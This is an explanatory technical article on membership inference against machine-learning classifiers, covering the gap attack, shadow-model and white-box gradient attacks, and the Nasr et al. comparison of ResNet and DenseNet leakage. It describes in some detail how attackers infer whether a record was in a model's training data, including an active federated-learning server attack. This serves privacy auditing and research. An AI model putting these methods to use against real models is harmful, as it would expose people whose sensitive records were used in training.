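# How model architecture and complexity affect membership leakage at equal generalisation error

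## Membership inference and the generalisation gap

Membership inference is the task of working out whether a particular record, such as a photograph, a year of purchases or a hospital file, was in a machine-learning model's training set. Membership alone can reveal sensitive information. If a clinic trained a model only on its cancer patients, anyone who learns that a person's file was in the training set also learns that person's diagnosis. Auditors use the same attacks as an easy way to test whether a model has memorised individual records.

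Models usually do better on their training data than on new data, and a common rule of thumb is to use the size of this generalisation gap as the size of the membership leak. The theorem behind the rule is much weaker than the rule itself, and it allows two models with the same gap to leak very different amounts.

### The guessing game

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, turned the task into a game between a challenger and an attacker.

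1. The challenger draws a training set at random from some population of records and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger tosses a fair coin. On heads, the challenger picks a record at random from the training set (a member). On tails, the challenger draws a fresh record from the same population (a non-member).
3. The attacker receives the record with its correct label, gets access to the model, and guesses how the coin fell. The attacker also knows the size of the training set and the distribution of the population.

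Members and non-members come from the same population, so the record alone does not reveal membership, and an attack can only beat chance by using the model. (A fresh record may also happen to be in the training set, but in a large population this is too rare to matter.) Membership leakage is how well the best available attack performs in this game.

The game starts with a new training set every time. This is essential because, as Aubinais, Gassiat and Piantanida (2023) point out in *Fundamental Limits of Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, the best attack on one fixed model with one fixed training set is always perfect, since one conceivable attack already contains the list of members. Leakage is therefore strictly a property of a training procedure and a population. An experiment on a single trained model estimates it using attacks that do not contain the list.

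A developer can measure the generalisation gap without running an attack. Training accuracy is the share of training records that the model classifies correctly, and test accuracy is the same share for records outside the training set. The generalisation gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy, and a model with a large gap overfits. Because error is one minus accuracy, the gap also equals test error minus training error.

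Training algorithms reduce a loss, a penalty for each prediction, rather than optimising accuracy directly. For classifiers, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. Two correct answers count the same towards accuracy, but one given with probability 0.99 has a loss of 0.01 and one given with probability 0.6 has a loss of 0.51. The loss gap is test loss minus training loss, so two models can have identical generalisation gaps but quite different loss gaps.

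### What the attacker can observe

In a black-box attack, the attacker chooses inputs and receives the model's outputs, which may be full lists of class probabilities or only the predicted labels. In a white-box attack, the attacker also has the weights and can therefore compute internal activations and gradients (the direction in which a training step on the record would move each weight). A white-box attacker can also run any black-box attack, so having the weights is never a disadvantage, but how much it helps has to be measured by experiment.

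Either attacker needs some idea of how a model's outputs differ between members and non-members. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) supplied the standard method, the shadow model. The attacker trains several shadow models on data similar to the target's, using the same algorithm or the same commercial service. Because the attacker chose the training sets, they know which records are members of each shadow model. They run members and non-members through the shadow models, label the outputs "in" or "out", and train a classifier to tell them apart. They then apply this classifier to the target's outputs. Shokri and colleagues used between 10 and 100 shadow models, depending on the data set.

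### Measuring an attack

Attack accuracy is the share of correct guesses on equal numbers of members and non-members, so blind guessing scores 50%. Yeom and colleagues rescale accuracy to an advantage (2 × accuracy − 1), which is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect attack. Advantage also equals the share of members the attacker correctly identifies minus the share of non-members it mistakes for members.

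Most attackers compute a score for each record and label records above a threshold as members. AUC, the area under the curve of true positive rate (TPR) against false positive rate (FPR) as the threshold varies, is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance. A stricter measure is TPR at 0.1% FPR, the share of members scoring above a threshold that only one non-member in a thousand exceeds.

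Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued for the strict measure in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* by comparing two hypothetical attackers. One identifies a known 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The other has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given person. Both have the same attack accuracy, but only the first breaches anyone's privacy.

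Carlini and colleagues trained a network on half of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, to 92% test accuracy with a generalisation gap of 8 points. An attacker who labels low-loss records as members reaches 60% accuracy on this model. But only 48% of the 1% of records with the lowest loss are members, while all of the 1% with the highest loss are non-members. The attacker can therefore identify some non-members but cannot reliably identify members, and the attack's true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate is zero. Carlini and colleagues proposed LiRA, a likelihood-ratio attack that sets a separate test for each record.

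Researchers now largely accept the argument for measuring TPR at low FPR. *LeakBoost* (2026), for example, treats it as the primary metric and AUC as a supplement. Much of the older evidence on architecture and leakage includes only attack accuracy or precision (the share of records called members that really are members), which describe leakage for the average record but reveal little about the most exposed one.

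### The gap attack

Yeom and colleagues consider an attacker against a model whose loss on any record lies between 0 and some maximum B. The attacker divides the model's loss on a record by B and answers "non-member" with that probability. It therefore always labels a record with zero loss a member and a record with loss B a non-member.

This attacker's advantage is the rate of "non-member" answers on non-members minus the rate of "non-member" answers on members. On non-members the rate is the average test loss divided by B. On members it is the average training loss divided by B. Hence

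advantage = (test loss − training loss) / B.

The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a correct one. With this loss, B is 1 and the attack is no longer random, because the attacker calls a record a member exactly when the model classifies it correctly. The advantage equals the generalisation gap, so the attack accuracy is one half plus half the gap. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) named this the gap attack in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*. Against a model with 100% training accuracy and 80% test accuracy, the attack is 60% accurate.

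Bentley, Gibney and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Membership Inference Vulnerability via Generalization Gap and Other Model Metrics*, generalised the formula to any share of members q, with training accuracy p₀ and test accuracy p₁. By Bayes' rule, a correctly classified record is more likely a member when q·p₀ exceeds (1 − q)·p₁, and a misclassified one is more likely a member when q·(1 − p₀) exceeds (1 − q)·(1 − p₁). The attacker chooses the likelier answer in each case. When that means "member" for correct answers and "non-member" for wrong ones, the attack accuracy is q·p₀ + (1 − q)·(1 − p₁), which reduces to the formula above for equal numbers of members and non-members. When members are very common or very rare, the gap may not help the attacker. With q at 90%, training accuracy at 95% and test accuracy at 80%, even a misclassified record is more likely a member than not, so this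 attacker does best by answering "member" every time.

The rule of thumb persists because the gap attack works surprisingly well for such a simple method. In *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models* (2020), it achieved 92.8% of the strongest tested attack's advantage on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, and 74.9% on a set of Texas hospital records. *Graph-Level Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2025) still uses it as the naive baseline.

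### A floor and not a ceiling

The theorem of Yeom and colleagues gives the success of one attacker, which is only a lower bound on what the best attacker can achieve. A large generalisation gap therefore proves that a model leaks membership, but a small gap does not rule out a leak. *Bounding Information Leakage in Machine Learning* (Del Grosso, Pichler and colleagues, 2021) extends the guarantee to some unbounded losses, provided that very large values are rare enough, and states explicitly that a small gap does not guarantee protection from membership inference.

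Later writing is not always so careful. Bentley and colleagues prove that their attack is optimal for an attacker who knows only the training accuracy, the test accuracy and whether the model got the record right. Given only that information, they add, "no attack can have higher accuracy". However, one of their theorems lists "access to the model" among the things given, so a reader could easily but mistakenly think that the gap limits what anyone with such access can do.

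Experiments by Bentley and colleagues show that attack accuracy can vary even when the model and its generalisation gap stay the same. On a CIFAR-10 network, their basic attack reached 74.6% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 77.8% when they sorted records by the model's confidence and applied the same rule within each band, and a shadow-model attack reached 79.3%. The difference can be much larger on other data, where they compare their attack with the shadow-model results of Shokri and colleagues. For a model that sorts shoppers into 100 types, they compute a precision of 0.603 for their attack, against 0.935 for the shadow-model attack. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the figures are 0.515 and 0.517. Bentley and colleagues' suggestion that shadow-model attacks mostly learn the generalisation gap is therefore plausible for MNIST but plainly wrong for the shopper model.

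An attacker who sees only predicted labels can still beat the gap attack. Choquette-Choo and colleagues queried the model many times on altered copies of a record (rotated, shifted, or with random noise added) and counted how often the predicted label stayed the same. Training records tend to lie further from the boundary between classes, so their labels change less often. In experiments on small, heavily overfitted image models, this method consistently beat the gap attack and roughly matched attacks that use confidence scores.

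The training procedure can guarantee a limit on membership leakage. Differential privacy, usually achieved by adding noise, guarantees that swapping one training record changes the probability of any resulting model by at most a factor of e^ε. Yeom and colleagues prove that no attacker can then have an advantage above e^ε − 1, regardless of the generalisation gap. At ε = 0.1, that is an advantage of about 0.105, or an attack accuracy of 55%.

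### What the best attack depends on

Everything the attacker observes about a record, such as a label, a list of probabilities or a gradient, has one distribution over many rounds of the game when the record is a member and another when it is not. The best possible attacker guesses whichever case makes the observation more probable. The success of this strategy depends only on the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one set of outcomes. For a finite list of outcomes, this distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

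*Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks* (Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) uses this textbook fact to show that the best membership advantage equals the total variation distance between the distributions of observed features for members and non-members. The best attack accuracy is therefore one half plus half that distance. The result holds for both black-box and white-box attacks, which differ only in the features they observe. Aubinais and colleagues prove a general theorem for attackers who observe the model's weights, and it gives the same result when there are equal numbers of members and non-members. Adding an observation can never shrink the distance, so the best possible white-box accuracy is at least as high as the best possible black-box accuracy.

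Kulynych and colleagues derive a condition they call distributional generalisation. A model generalises in the ordinary sense if its average loss is the same on training data and new data, whereas it generalises distributionally, with respect to some property, if the whole distribution of that property is the same on both. Distributional generalisation of everything the attacker observes is necessary and sufficient for the attack to do no better than guessing. Equal average losses are not sufficient. Suppose every member has a loss of 0.5, while 90% of non-members have a loss of 0 and the other 10% a loss of 5. Both averages are 0.5, so the loss gap is zero, yet an attacker can use the loss to tell members from non-members without error.

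Kulynych and colleagues give one case in which the generalisation gap alone determines membership leakage, where the attacker sees only whether the model got the record right. That observation has two values, so the training and test accuracies fully determine its distributions for members and non-members, and the distance between those distributions is the generalisation gap. Only for this attacker does the gap attack give an upper bound on leakage as well as a lower bound.

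Shokri and colleagues attacked a shopping model with 66% test accuracy and a hospital model with 55%. With the full list of probabilities, their attack accuracy was 92% on the shopping model and 83% on the hospital model. With only the predicted label, it fell to 66% and 73%. This is almost exactly what the gap attack would score (about 67% and 73%) if both models had near-perfect training accuracy, as overfitted networks of this kind tend to.

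Yeom and colleagues give a second case, a regression whose errors are normally distributed around zero, with a larger standard deviation for non-members than for members. The ratio of the two standard deviations determines how well the best attack on the error can perform. If the standard deviation is twice as large for non-members, that attack has an advantage of about 0.32 and an accuracy of 66%. In both cases, the generalisation gap is enough to determine the attack's advantage because nothing else that affects it can vary. A neural network's confidences can vary in other ways even when the gap is fixed.

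Nobody can compute the total variation distance over the weights of a deep network. When Del Grosso and colleagues tested their bounds on image classifiers, they had to use ordinary attacks because the models had too many parameters to compute the optimal one. Published leakage figures for deep networks are therefore lower bounds on what an optimal attacker could achieve. When one architecture appears to leak more than another, part of the difference may come from how well the chosen attack suits each of them.

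### Two models with the same gap

An invented example shows how much membership leakage can vary between models with the same generalisation gap. Models A and B both have 100% training accuracy and 80% test accuracy. The attacker sees whether an answer is wrong, correct with lower confidence, or correct with high confidence.

| | Wrong | Correct, less confident | Correct, very confident |
|---|---|---|---|
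| Members, models A and B | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Non-members, model A | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Non-members, model B | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

For model A, the differences between members and non-members are 0.20, 0.02 and 0.18, which add up to 0.40. The distance is half of that, 0.2, so the best attack accuracy is 60%, the same as the gap attack's. Using confidence doesn't improve accuracy because, among correct answers, the ratio of very confident to less confident is nine to one for both members and non-members.

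For model B the differences are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50. They add up to 1, so the distance is 0.5 and the best attack accuracy is 75%. The attacker reaches this accuracy by calling a record a member only when the model's answer is correct and very confident, which correctly flags 90% of members and wrongly flags 40% of non-members. A gap attack on model B still scores 60%, so an auditor who ran only that attack would rate the two models as equally safe.

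Ranking records by how much more probable their outcome is for members, and splitting ties evenly, gives an AUC of 0.60 for A and 0.76 for B, so B leaks a good deal about the average member. It still reveals almost nothing with certainty about any individual. TPR at 0.1% FPR is tiny for both models, at 0.125% for A and 0.225% for B, if the attacker picks at random among the most suspicious records until it reaches the false-positive limit.

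A and B differ in how confident the model is on new records that it gets right. Design, size, training method and data could each affect that confidence, but the table includes nothing about architecture.

### Leakage with almost no gap

Yeom and colleagues explored how far membership leakage can diverge from the generalisation gap by designing a training algorithm that colludes with the attacker. The algorithm and the attacker share a few secret keys. Each key defines one pseudorandom function that turns a record's input into a meaningless new input, and another that assigns it an arbitrary label. For every real training record and every key, the algorithm adds the new input and its label to the training set. It then trains in the usual way.

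To test a record, the attacker scrambles it with each key and has the model classify the results. If every prediction matches the arbitrary label, the record was a member. With ten classes and three keys, a non-member would pass by chance about one time in a thousand.

Yeom and colleagues tested the colluding attack with three keys on convolutional networks of eight sizes. Test accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points on MNIST, 4.7 on CIFAR-10 and 3.1 on CIFAR-100. In sufficiently large networks, the attacker's advantage reached at least 0.98 on all three datasets, or an attack accuracy of at least 99%. The larger MNIST networks had a generalisation gap below 2 points, so the gap attack could not have exceeded 51% accuracy on them. On CIFAR-100 the gap was at least 80 points, yet the colluding attacker did about as well as on MNIST.

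The trick does not contradict the results on total variation distance. The MNIST network's outputs on the record itself may hardly differ between members and non-members. They differ on other inputs, which look like noise to anyone without the keys. A black-box attacker can query any input, so an account of leakage based only on the record's own loss will miss such channels.

The attacker's advantage also depended on network size. It rose steeply around an intermediate width and was fairly flat elsewhere, which Yeom and colleagues interpreted as a need for a minimum capacity to fit arbitrary data. This is an early but narrow sign that parameter count could affect leakage independently of the generalisation gap. The training data deliberately included thousands of random labels for the networks to store, and ordinary training may use spare capacity quite differently.

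Del Grosso and colleagues give a theoretical counterexample that needs no secret keys. Their model returns the exact answer for every training record and an answer that is off by about D for any other input. The loss is therefore zero for members and about D for non-members, so the attacker is never wrong, even though the loss gap D can be arbitrarily small. Whether D counts as small depends on the units, and the gap is infinite under the ratio of errors that Yeom and colleagues use for regression. The example still shows that a small difference in average loss does not by itself rule out membership leakage.

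### Early evidence from commercial services

Constructions show what is possible, but experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary models with similar gaps leak differently. This question goes back to the first paper on the subject. Shokri and colleagues trained models to predict which of 100 types a shopper belonged to, using 10,000 records that each listed which of 600 products a customer had bought. They used Google's prediction service, Amazon's service in two settings, and a small neural network of their own. They concluded that different models leak different amounts "even if the models are overfitted to the same degree", citing the accuracies below. The gap and the gap attack's precision are calculated from those accuracies. The last column is the median over the 100 classes.

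| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) | Gap attack precision | Shadow-model attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 99.9% | 65.6% | 34.3 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Amazon, 10 passes over the data | 94.1% | 46.8% | 47.3 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Amazon, 100 passes over the data | 100% | 50.4% | 49.6 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Own neural network | 83.0% | 67.0% | 16.0 | 0.55 | lower than Google's |

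The table cannot support the remark as worded, because the gaps range from 16 to nearly 50 points. In one respect it supports a stronger claim, that leakage does not simply rise with the gap. Google's model leaks the most, even though its gap is clearly smaller than either Amazon model's and the gap attack would rank it as the safest of the three. The two Amazon models are the closest to a matched pair, with gaps that differ by 2.3 points and median precisions that differ by 0.10. They came from one service under different settings for the number of passes and the penalty on large weights.

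The table is weak evidence about architecture. Shokri and colleagues name "structure and type" as the likely cause, but neither company disclosed what kind of model it had trained, or how, so the cause could be anything that happened inside the service.

Data can produce the same effect when the service is held fixed. Three of the models that Shokri and colleagues trained with Google's service have gaps within four points of each other: 30.7 for shoppers in 50 classes, 32.7 for people's movements around Bangkok in 30 classes, and 34.0 for shoppers in 100 classes. The gap attack has a precision of about 0.6 on all three, but the shadow-model attack reached 0.86, 0.68 and 0.94 respectively. Shokri and colleagues suggest that a model with more classes has to retain more about its training records. Whatever the reason, a comparison of architectures has to hold the data and classes fixed as well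 as the gap. Nasr and colleagues came closer to this by comparing two image-classification architectures, a ResNet and a DenseNet, on the same task.

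## Nasr and colleagues' comparison of ResNet and DenseNet

Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, attacked two public networks, a ResNet and a DenseNet, that sort the same photographs into the same 100 classes. The ResNet has a generalisation gap of 16 points and the DenseNet 18. An attacker with the weights was right about membership 64.3% of the time on the ResNet and 74.3% on the DenseNet. Nasr and colleagues concluded that generalisation error "is not the right metric" for white-box leakage. They attributed the difference to capacity, since the DenseNet has fifteen times as many parameters. Later measurements support their conclusion about generalisation error, but their capacity explanation is much weaker, because the networks also differ in other ways that could explain the difference in leakage.

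Both networks come from bearpaw's *pytorch-classification* (2017), a public collection of image classifiers, so Nasr and colleagues had no influence on their training. In a ResNet, each block of layers adds its input to its output, which makes very deep networks easier to train. In a DenseNet, each layer receives the concatenated outputs of all earlier layers in its block. Nasr and colleagues also attacked the collection's AlexNet, which is older and simpler, with five convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. All three were trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100, so the 10,000 test images are non-members.

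### Why gradients can reveal members

Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the algorithm takes a small random batch of training records, computes the gradient of their average loss with respect to the weights, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. Repeated steps push the members' gradients towards zero. Training never uses non-members, so their gradients shrink only to the extent that what the network learns from members generalises to them.

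Nasr and colleagues also argue from the size of the gradients. A gradient has one component for every weight, so the DenseNet's gradients have 25.6 million components, far more than the number of training records. They argue that such a large vector cannot behave the same way on new records as on training records, even when the predictions do. However, the ResNet also has more weights than training records (34 per record, compared with about 512 for the DenseNet), so the argument applies to both networks and is not enough by itself to predict how much more one should leak.

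Training pushes the average gradient towards zero, but individual gradients can stay large if they cancel out. They all become small only when the network fits nearly every training record with high confidence. The signal should therefore be strongest in a network that fits its training set completely, such as the DenseNet but not the ResNet.

### The attack step by step

The attack is itself a neural network, which takes its input from the target network's internal computations.

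1. **Forward pass.** The attacker runs a record through the target and keeps the output of each hidden layer, the final class probabilities and the loss.
2. **Backward pass.** The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each layer's weights. Training uses the same computation, but here the weights stay as they are.
3. **One component per layer.** Each layer's output and each layer's gradient goes into its own small network, and so do the loss and the correct label. The gradient components start with a convolutional layer of 1,000 filters, followed by two fully connected layers of 128 and 64 units. The other components have only the two fully connected layers.
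4. **Combining network.** Four more layers combine the results into a single number, the estimated probability that the record is a member.
5. **Training on known members.** The attack network learns from records whose membership the attacker already knows, in batches that are half members and half non-members.

Splitting the work by layer keeps the attack network small enough to learn from limited data, but the attacker still needs to know a great deal. On CIFAR-100, Nasr and colleagues trained the attack on 25,000 members, half of the target's training set, and 5,000 non-members. They tested it on another 5,000 members and 5,000 non-members. They trained for 100 passes and kept the version with the highest test accuracy, which biases the results slightly upwards.

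Nasr and colleagues also attacked fully connected networks trained on shopping records (Purchase100) and Texas hospital records (Texas100). The Texas100 target had 10,000 training records, but they list 5,000 members for training the attack and 10,000 for testing it. Either at least one of these numbers is wrong or the two sets overlapped, in which case the attack accuracy for Texas100 is probably too high.

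### What the last layer's gradient contains

An attacker does not need the weights to work out most of what the last layer's gradient reveals. Let h be the features, meaning the output of the second-to-last layer. The last layer multiplies h by a weight matrix W and adds a constant for each class, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into class probabilities p. Let e be the list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. With the usual negative-logarithm loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to the scores is p − e. Each weight connects one feature to one score, so by the chain rule

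∂L/∂W = (p − e) hᵀ.

The norm of this matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is the product of two simpler norms:

‖∂L/∂W‖ = ‖p − e‖ × ‖h‖.

The output error, ‖p − e‖, depends only on the probabilities and the correct label, both of which a black-box attacker may have. Only the feature norm, ‖h‖, requires access to the network's internals.

The output error also adds little information beyond the model's confidence in the correct class. If that class has probability c, the output error lies between 1 − c and about 1.41 × (1 − c), depending on how the remaining probability spreads over the wrong classes. It is at most about 0.014 when c = 0.99 and at least 0.4 when c = 0.6. The last layer's gradient norm can therefore reveal more about membership than the full output only if members and non-members with similar outputs have different feature norms.

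The complete last-layer gradient contains no information beyond the output error and the features. An attacker who has the probabilities, the label and the features can compute it exactly. If a trained attack network does better with the gradient, this may be because the same information is easier to learn from in that form. Gradients of earlier layers also depend on the weights of the layers after them, so only a white-box attacker can compute these gradients directly.

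Researchers still use these signals. *Revisiting Privacy Risks in Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (2026) includes two white-box attacks based on the probability of the correct class and the gradient norm of the last linear layer. *ImpMIA* (2025) uses a simpler baseline with no attack network, which ranks records by gradient norm in each layer, smallest first, and averages the ranks.

### The results

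The table gives the main results of Nasr and colleagues. The gap and gap attack columns are calculated from the two accuracies and do not appear in their paper. The last three columns give the accuracy of their attack when it uses the final output, the outputs of the hidden layers, or the gradients.

| Target | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) | Gap attack | Black-box | White-box, outputs | White-box, gradients |
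|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 99% | 44% | 55 | 77.5% | 74.2% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 89% | 73% | 16 | 58% | 62.2% | 62.2% | 64.3% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 100% | 82% | 18 | 59% | 67.7% | 67.7% | 74.3% |
| Texas100, fully connected | 81.6% | 52% | 29.6 | 64.8% | 63.0% | 63.3% | 68.3% |
| Purchase100, fully connected | 100% | 80% | 20 | 60% | 67.6% | 67.6% | 73.4% |

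Based on the generalisation gap alone, the DenseNet should be one percentage point easier to attack than the ResNet. The black-box attack was 5.5 points more accurate on the DenseNet, and the gradient attack was 10 points more accurate. The DenseNet therefore leaks more even to an attacker without the weights. With 10,000 test records, the standard error of each accuracy is about half a point, so the choice of test records cannot explain differences this large. The standard error does not account for variation between training runs, and the comparison included only one network of each kind.

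The DenseNet also leaked more than the ResNet against attackers who knew less. Nasr and colleagues built an attack that needs no known members. It compresses each record's features into a single number and sorts the records into two clusters, labelling the cluster with smaller gradients as members. This attack was 63.1% accurate on the ResNet and 71.2% on the DenseNet. When they trained an attack on a single shadow model, accuracy was 60.9% on the ResNet and 64.2% on the DenseNet, a difference of only 3.3 points.

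A fine-tuning experiment allows a comparison within one architecture. Nasr and colleagues trained a DenseNet on 60% of the CIFAR-100 training set and then fine-tuned it on the rest. The fine-tuned network had 100% training accuracy and 64.3% test accuracy, a gap of 35.7 points, about twice that of the public DenseNet. Yet their attack distinguished the original training records from non-members with 74.6% accuracy, almost the same as the 74.3% in the table. The comparison is imperfect because the attacker saw the network both before and after fine-tuning, but the much larger gap made little difference to the attack's accuracy.

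AlexNet's 55-point gap between training and test accuracy implies a gap attack accuracy of 77.5%, higher than the white-box attack's 75.1%. The black-box attack on Texas100 also does worse than the gap attack. Since the best attack can never do worse than the gap attack, either the trained attack networks were well short of optimal or some of the reported model accuracies are wrong. A later measurement of AlexNet's training accuracy suggests that an error in its reported accuracy explains at least part of the discrepancy for that model.

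Nasr and colleagues give the black-box accuracy on the DenseNet as 54.5% in their introduction but 67.7% in their results table. Gradients seem to add almost 20 points to the first figure but only 6.6 to the second. The table's figure is more credible, since 54.5% would be worse than the gap attack. Even 6.6 points may overstate the benefit of gradients, because Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, reached 73.7% on the public DenseNet with only a confidence threshold for each class.

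### Hidden layers and repeated observation

Nasr and colleagues found that a white-box attacker learns almost nothing about training records from hidden-layer outputs beyond what the final output shows. In their main table, hidden-layer outputs added nothing on the ResNet, the DenseNet or Purchase100, 0.3 points on Texas100 and 0.4 points on AlexNet.

Nasr and colleagues examined AlexNet layer by layer. The attack was 74.6% accurate using only the final layer's output, 74.1% using the layer before it, and 72.9% using the layer before that. Using all three outputs together also gave 74.6%. Gradients showed the same pattern, with 75.1% for the last layer and 74.6%, 73.5% and 72.6% for the three layers before it. Combining the gradients of all four layers gave 75.15%, and adding the remaining gradients and outputs gave 75.18%. With 10,000 test records, differences of a few hundredths of a point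 are far too small to be meaningful.

Nasr and colleagues explain that early layers detect simple features, such as edges, that look much the same in members and non-members. Later layers have to link abstract features to particular classes, and the network stores details of its training records there. This may well be right, but AlexNet is a poor test of whether deeper access helps, since gradients added less than a point there at best. Nasr and colleagues give no such layer-by-layer breakdown for the DenseNet, where gradients added the most.

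Attackers can learn more by observing a network throughout its training. In federated learning, several participants train a shared network by updating it on their own data and sending the new weights to a central server, which averages them. Nasr and colleagues used four participants and had the server passively record each one's updates from five passes over the data. The server's attack accuracy was 85.1% on AlexNet and 79.2% on the DenseNet, compared with 75.1% and 74.3% for the finished public networks, although the federated networks also had smaller training sets. Later observations were more useful. On AlexNet, accuracy was 57.4% with five observations from the first 25 passes and 85.1% with five between passes 100 and 300. On Texas100 and Purchase100, repeated observation gave slightly lower accuracy (66.4% and 72.4%) than attacking a single finished network. A participant who saw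 only the averaged weights reached 72.2% on the DenseNet. A server that actively interfered had the highest accuracy, at 87.3%. It cut one participant off from the others' updates and changed the weights to raise the loss on the records of interest. If a record was a member, the participant's own training quickly lowered the loss again. There are no federated results for the ResNet.

### New measurements of the same networks

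Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, downloaded networks from the same collection and measured them again. They gave the attacker membership labels for up to 80% of the records and tested it on the rest. Besides attacks based on the target model's confidence, they tried a simple gradient attack that applied logistic regression to seven summary statistics of the gradient, such as its norms and skewness. They also reported results separately for records that the target model classified correctly.

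The gap and gap attack rows in the table below are again calculated from the accuracies. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations in percentage points.

| CIFAR-100 | AlexNet | ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 92.5% | 95.8% | 99.98% |
| Test accuracy | 43.9% | 74.1% | 82.8% |
| Gap (points) | 48.6 | 21.7 | 17.2 |
| Gap attack | 74.3% | 60.8% | 58.6% |
| Confidence attack, all records | 74.0% | 61.7% | 66.7% |
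| *Correctly classified records only:* | | | |
| Mean confidence, members | 89.9% (15.8) | 94.2% (11.4) | 99.96% (0.5) |
| Mean confidence, non-members | 85.1% (20.0) | 90.9% (15.7) | 94.7% (13.1) |
| Confidence attack | 55.1% | 54.0% | 60.6% |
| Gradient attack | 57.7% | 53.0% | 69.7% |
| False-positive rate of gradient attack | 31.5% | 37.7% | 8.0% |

The attack accuracies on all records are close to the black-box results of Nasr and colleagues (74.2%, 62.2% and 67.7%), but two of the training accuracies are quite different. AlexNet's is 92.5% instead of 99%, which puts the gap attack at 74.3%, just below the white-box attack's 75.1%. The anomaly in the earlier table could therefore come from an error in one training accuracy. The ResNet's training accuracy is 95.8% instead of 89%, which makes its gap larger than the DenseNet's. If these figures are right, the DenseNet leaks more despite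 its smaller gap, which is even stronger evidence against the rule of thumb.

It is unclear whether Nasr and colleagues attacked the same ResNet file as Rezaei and Liu. They report test accuracies of 73% and 74.1% respectively, but bearpaw lists two 110-layer residual networks with 1.70 million parameters, and their test accuracies are 71.1% and 76.4%. The DenseNet figures agree much better, with test accuracies between 82% and 83% in all three sources.

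The results for correctly classified records are the most informative because they exclude the generalisation gap. The gap attack labels all of these records as members, so it scores exactly 50% on both networks. The gradient attack scored 53.0% on the ResNet and 69.7% on the DenseNet, a larger difference than Nasr and colleagues found on all records. If this accuracy gives members and non-members equal weight, as Rezaei and Liu's other balanced figures do, the attack identified about 47% of the DenseNet's correctly classified members and wrongly flagged 8% of the non-members.

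Much of the difference in leakage comes from the models' confidence. When the DenseNet classifies a member correctly, its confidence is almost always close to 100%. On correctly classified non-members, its confidence averages 94.7% and varies far more. The ResNet's confidence varies widely on both groups, and its averages are only about three points apart. Model B in the previous section's invented example leaks more than model A for the same reason.

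Rezaei and Liu themselves are more sceptical. They stress the high false-positive rates of confidence attacks (65% on the DenseNet for all records) and say that even the best attacks barely beat the gap attack. But they report a gap attack accuracy of 72.0% on the DenseNet, while their own training and test accuracies imply 58.6%. Their CIFAR-10 figures are within a point of what their accuracies imply. With the corrected figure, the confidence attack beats the gap attack by about 8 points on the DenseNet and about 1 point on the ResNet.

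Their concern about false positives is still justified. A false-positive rate of 8% is far above the 0.1% used by the strict measure, and results at one rate do not carry over to the other. When Carlini and colleagues added gradient norms to their own attack, AUC improved but the true-positive rate at low false-positive rates did not.

### Whether capacity explains the difference

Nasr and colleagues suggest that the large capacity that lets a network learn complex tasks also leads it to memorise more about its training records. Their results are consistent with this explanation, since the DenseNet has 25.62 million parameters and the ResNet has 1.7 million. But the two networks also differ in other ways, including depth and the pattern of connections, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the number of parameters.

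Training is one such difference. According to Nasr and colleagues, the public networks were tuned for the best test accuracy "using different regularization techniques". These techniques limit overfitting and can directly affect an attack on gradients. *ImpMIA*, for example, notes that gradient-norm methods fail under strong data augmentation, in which the network trains on randomly altered copies of its images. The length of training matters too. When Rezaei and Liu trained an AlexNet on CIFAR-10, confidence attacks were close to guessing for about the first 80 passes, until the test loss stopped improving. Two networks with the same design could therefore leak different amounts if their training stopped at different stages.

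How well each network fits its training set is another confound. The DenseNet classifies essentially every training image correctly, while the ResNet misclassifies 11% of them by one measurement and 4% by the other. Similar accuracy gaps can therefore hide very different losses. Rezaei and Liu found an average confidence on members of 99.95% for the DenseNet and 91.1% for the ResNet. A member with the DenseNet's average confidence has a loss of only 0.0005, whereas the ResNet's average loss on members must be at least 0.093. (The average of a negative logarithm is never less than the negative logarithm of the average.)

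Average confidence drops by similar amounts from members to non-members, 20 points on the DenseNet and 21 points on the ResNet, so comparing it would not reveal the difference in leakage either. The networks differ in how much confidence varies among members, with a standard deviation of 1 point on the DenseNet and 18 points on the ResNet.

The other networks that Nasr and colleagues attacked allow a rough check of the effect of capacity. The next table compares parameter count and training accuracy with the number of points by which the gradient attack beat the gap attack. The parameter counts of the two fully connected networks follow from their layer sizes. The other counts come from bearpaw and are for the CIFAR-10 versions, which have slightly smaller final layers.

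| Target | Parameters | Training accuracy | Gradient attack minus gap attack (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 25.6 million | 100% | 15.3 |
| Purchase100, fully connected | 1.3 million | 100% | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 1.7 million | 89% | 6.3 |
| Texas100, fully connected | 7.0 million | 81.6% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 2.5 million | 99% | −2.4 |

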